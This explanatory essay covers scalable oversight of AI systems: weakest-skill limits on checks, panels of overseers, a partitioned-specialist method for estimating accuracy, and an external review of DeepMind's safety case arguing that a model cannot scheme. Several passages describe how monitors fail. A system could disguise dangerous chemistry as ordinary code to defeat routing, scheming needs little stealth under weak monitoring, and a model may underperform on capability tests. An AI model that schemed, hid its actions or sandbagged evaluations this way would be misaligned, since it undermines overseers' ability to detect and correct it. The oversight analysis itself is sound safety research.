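Many checks need several skills at once. To approve a change to a chemical plant's control software, a reviewer has to understand the code, the chemistry and the plant's safety rules. If the reviewer has enough of skill k with probability p_k, and a failure in any skill ruins the check, the chance of success lies between two limits:

1 − Σ(1 − p_k) ≤ P(success) ≤ the smallest p_k

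Suppose a reviewer applies three skills correctly with probabilities of 99, 95 and 70 percent, and the review succeeds only when all three are applied correctly. The probability of success is then between 64 and 70 percent, whether or not the failures are independent. Perfecting the first two skills would raise the reviewer's average but leave the upper limit at 70 percent.

The lower limit also applies to the steps of a chain. If each of three steps fails at most 5 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds at least 85 percent of the time, even if errors carry over from one step to the next. Multiplying the three success rates would give 86 percent, but that assumes the steps fail independently. The lower limit soon becomes useless as the steps get less reliable, and it falls below zero if each of the three fails more than a third of the time.

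The upper limit applies only to skills that nothing else can replace. Redwood Research notes that an AI system doing safety research need not be superhuman at every part of it, because its strengths can make up for some of its weaknesses. Weakness in other skills can hold up the whole project. Redwood's candidates for such skills include judgement about messy conceptual problems and good strategic decision-making where feedback is poor. It recommends improving these skills in particular, partly because AI companies may not prioritise them.

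If an AI system gains its last necessary skill long after the others, it could be far beyond people in other respects by the time it can do the job. For that reason, Redwood Research wants AI systems to gain the necessary skills early, and prefers handing over work to systems only a little above the minimum required. Each necessary skill has its own minimum, so a high overall score doesn't show that a system meets them all.

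### Panels that cover each other's gaps

Several overseers can together check a system that none of them could check alone. In the invented battery of coding, mathematics and translation, system A scored 80, 70 and 60, and system C scored 50, 40 and 90. A new system with scores of 75, 65 and 85 is incomparable with both. But A is better than the new system at coding and mathematics, and C is better at translation, so a panel of A and C has a member that outperforms the new system on every skill tested.

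To benefit from this, the developer has to send each task to the right panel member. Suppose one overseer is 200 Elo points ahead of the system in code and 200 behind in chemistry, and another has the opposite strengths. With correct routing, the panel succeeds 76 percent of the time in both domains. If one task in ten goes to the wrong member, success falls to 71 percent. A system that could make all its dangerous chemistry look like ordinary code would reduce the panel's success on those tasks to 24 percent.

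Having both members check everything avoids the need for routing. If either can object and their misses are independent, the panel catches 82 percent of problems. If the better member already catches everything the other would, the panel catches only 76 percent, the same as the better member alone. A second check can also add false alarms. If each member wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless work, and these errors are independent, the panel wrongly objects to nearly 10 percent.

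Panels have more trouble with a task that needs two skills at once. Suppose a program sets a reaction to an unsafe temperature. The programmer can find the temperature in the program but doesn't know it is unsafe, and the chemist knows the safe range but can't read the program. They can divide the task if the programmer passes the temperature to the chemist. If each part has an independent 76 percent chance of success, they succeed 58 percent of the time. If nobody can separate the two parts, one member has to do the whole check, and the weakest-skill limit caps the chance of success at 24 percent.

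### Specialists who can only rule things out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) develops a way to use human specialists when nobody knows enough to answer a question alone. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. In the method, each of a question's K possible answers belongs to a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

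The evaluator can estimate an AI system's accuracy, A, from the noes alone. A correct answer never matches the option that the specialist has ruled out. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, then

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

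For example, if there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent.

Each no carries less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many noes to get an equally precise estimate. With four options (K = 4) and 70 percent accuracy (A = 0.7), this is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it is 71 times.

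Yin and colleagues tested the method on abstracts of medical papers, sorted by type of disease. The estimate of a model's accuracy was 70.4 percent from full answers, 68.8 percent from noes alone, and 69.7 percent from a weighted combination. The combined estimate had a standard deviation of 0.73 points, compared with 0.96 for full answers. Programs that used the estimates as feedback to search for better ways of organising AI agents outperformed designs made by hand on three benchmarks. However, the researchers generated the specialists' replies from known correct answers, so these results don't show how well real specialists would do.

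Choosing specialists at random removes the need for correct routing. But the method measures a system's average accuracy and can't catch a particular dangerous answer. It also assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one field. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to find software faults by asking the engineers responsible for each component whether the fault lies there. If the fault came from the way two components interact, every engineer might reasonably say no.

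Specialists' errors can also distort the estimate, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are four options, the system is right 95 percent of the time, and specialists fail to recognise a case from their own field one time in ten. If the system's errors and the specialists' errors are unrelated, about 3 percent of the specialists' "no" answers will rule out the correct option, and the system's estimated accuracy will fall to 86 percent. As the system improves, specialists' errors account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

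### Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous skill

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something. This argument needs to show only that the model lacks particular skills, not that it is weak overall. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It was a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

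*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. The first premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. This applies the weakest-skill limit to the overseen system, whose chance of causing severe harm can't be higher than its chance of having whichever skill it is less likely to have. The argument would be unaffected if the model were far better than people at mathematics.

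The argument works only if both skills are necessary, and the reviewers doubt that top human-level stealth is. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved stealth. The CrowdStrike case is above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss is below it. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence about deliberate sabotage, but they do count against DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

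How much stealth a model needs also depends on the overseer. The reviewers point out in their initial notes that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. An inability claim is therefore partly a comparison between the model's skill at hiding and the overseer's skill at looking, and it can become false if oversight gets worse.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these skills on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. The case does not prove that the model performed as well as it could on the tests, or make clear which tools and stored information it would have in deployment. The reviewers also noted that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although it may be partial.

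Partial ability matters because a model that fails every test may still succeed in deployment. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 opportunities in deployment, that rate would produce about 30 successes. This calculation already assumes that the model tried as hard in the test as it would in deployment and had the same tools.

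Inability claims also hold only for a limited time. DeepMind's case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers criticise this limit because it does not depend on anything measurable. They add that developers are trying to improve some of the underlying skills. Situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and understanding what others believe helps it in conversation as well as in deception. The reviewers want a safety case to name the events that would require a new assessment, such as an update to the model or a wider deployment.

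In these criticisms, the reviewers judge the case by the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or published it as research. They praise its clear structure and the release of its tests. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that a particular model, with particular tools, succeeds at a necessary skill no more than a stated share of the time against a particular form of oversight.

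### A system that is better than every overseer

In the limiting case, one system is better than every available overseer at every relevant skill. Each overseer is then comparable to the system and literally weaker than it, even if some overseers are incomparable with each other. A panel can no longer help by supplying a member who is better than the system at the task in hand, and correct routing can find only the member who is least far behind.

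A panel can still catch more errors than a single overseer if its members miss different ones. Suppose five overseers are each 200 points behind the system and each catch 24 percent of its errors. If their misses are independent, 75 percent of the errors will be caught by at least one of them. At 400 points behind, each catches 9 percent and the five together catch 38 percent. If they all miss the same errors, the panel catches no more than one overseer would.

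A system can also be better than its overseer at every task without being better at every check. An overseer who knows a quick test for a wrong matrix product can use it on a system that is better at mathematics in every other way. Similarly, the specialists in Yin and colleagues' method need to judge reliably whether an illness belongs to their field, but they don't need to be better than the AI system at diagnosis. If the system is better at that judgement too, more of the disagreements will come from the specialists' mistakes, and the evaluator will need another way to find out who is right.
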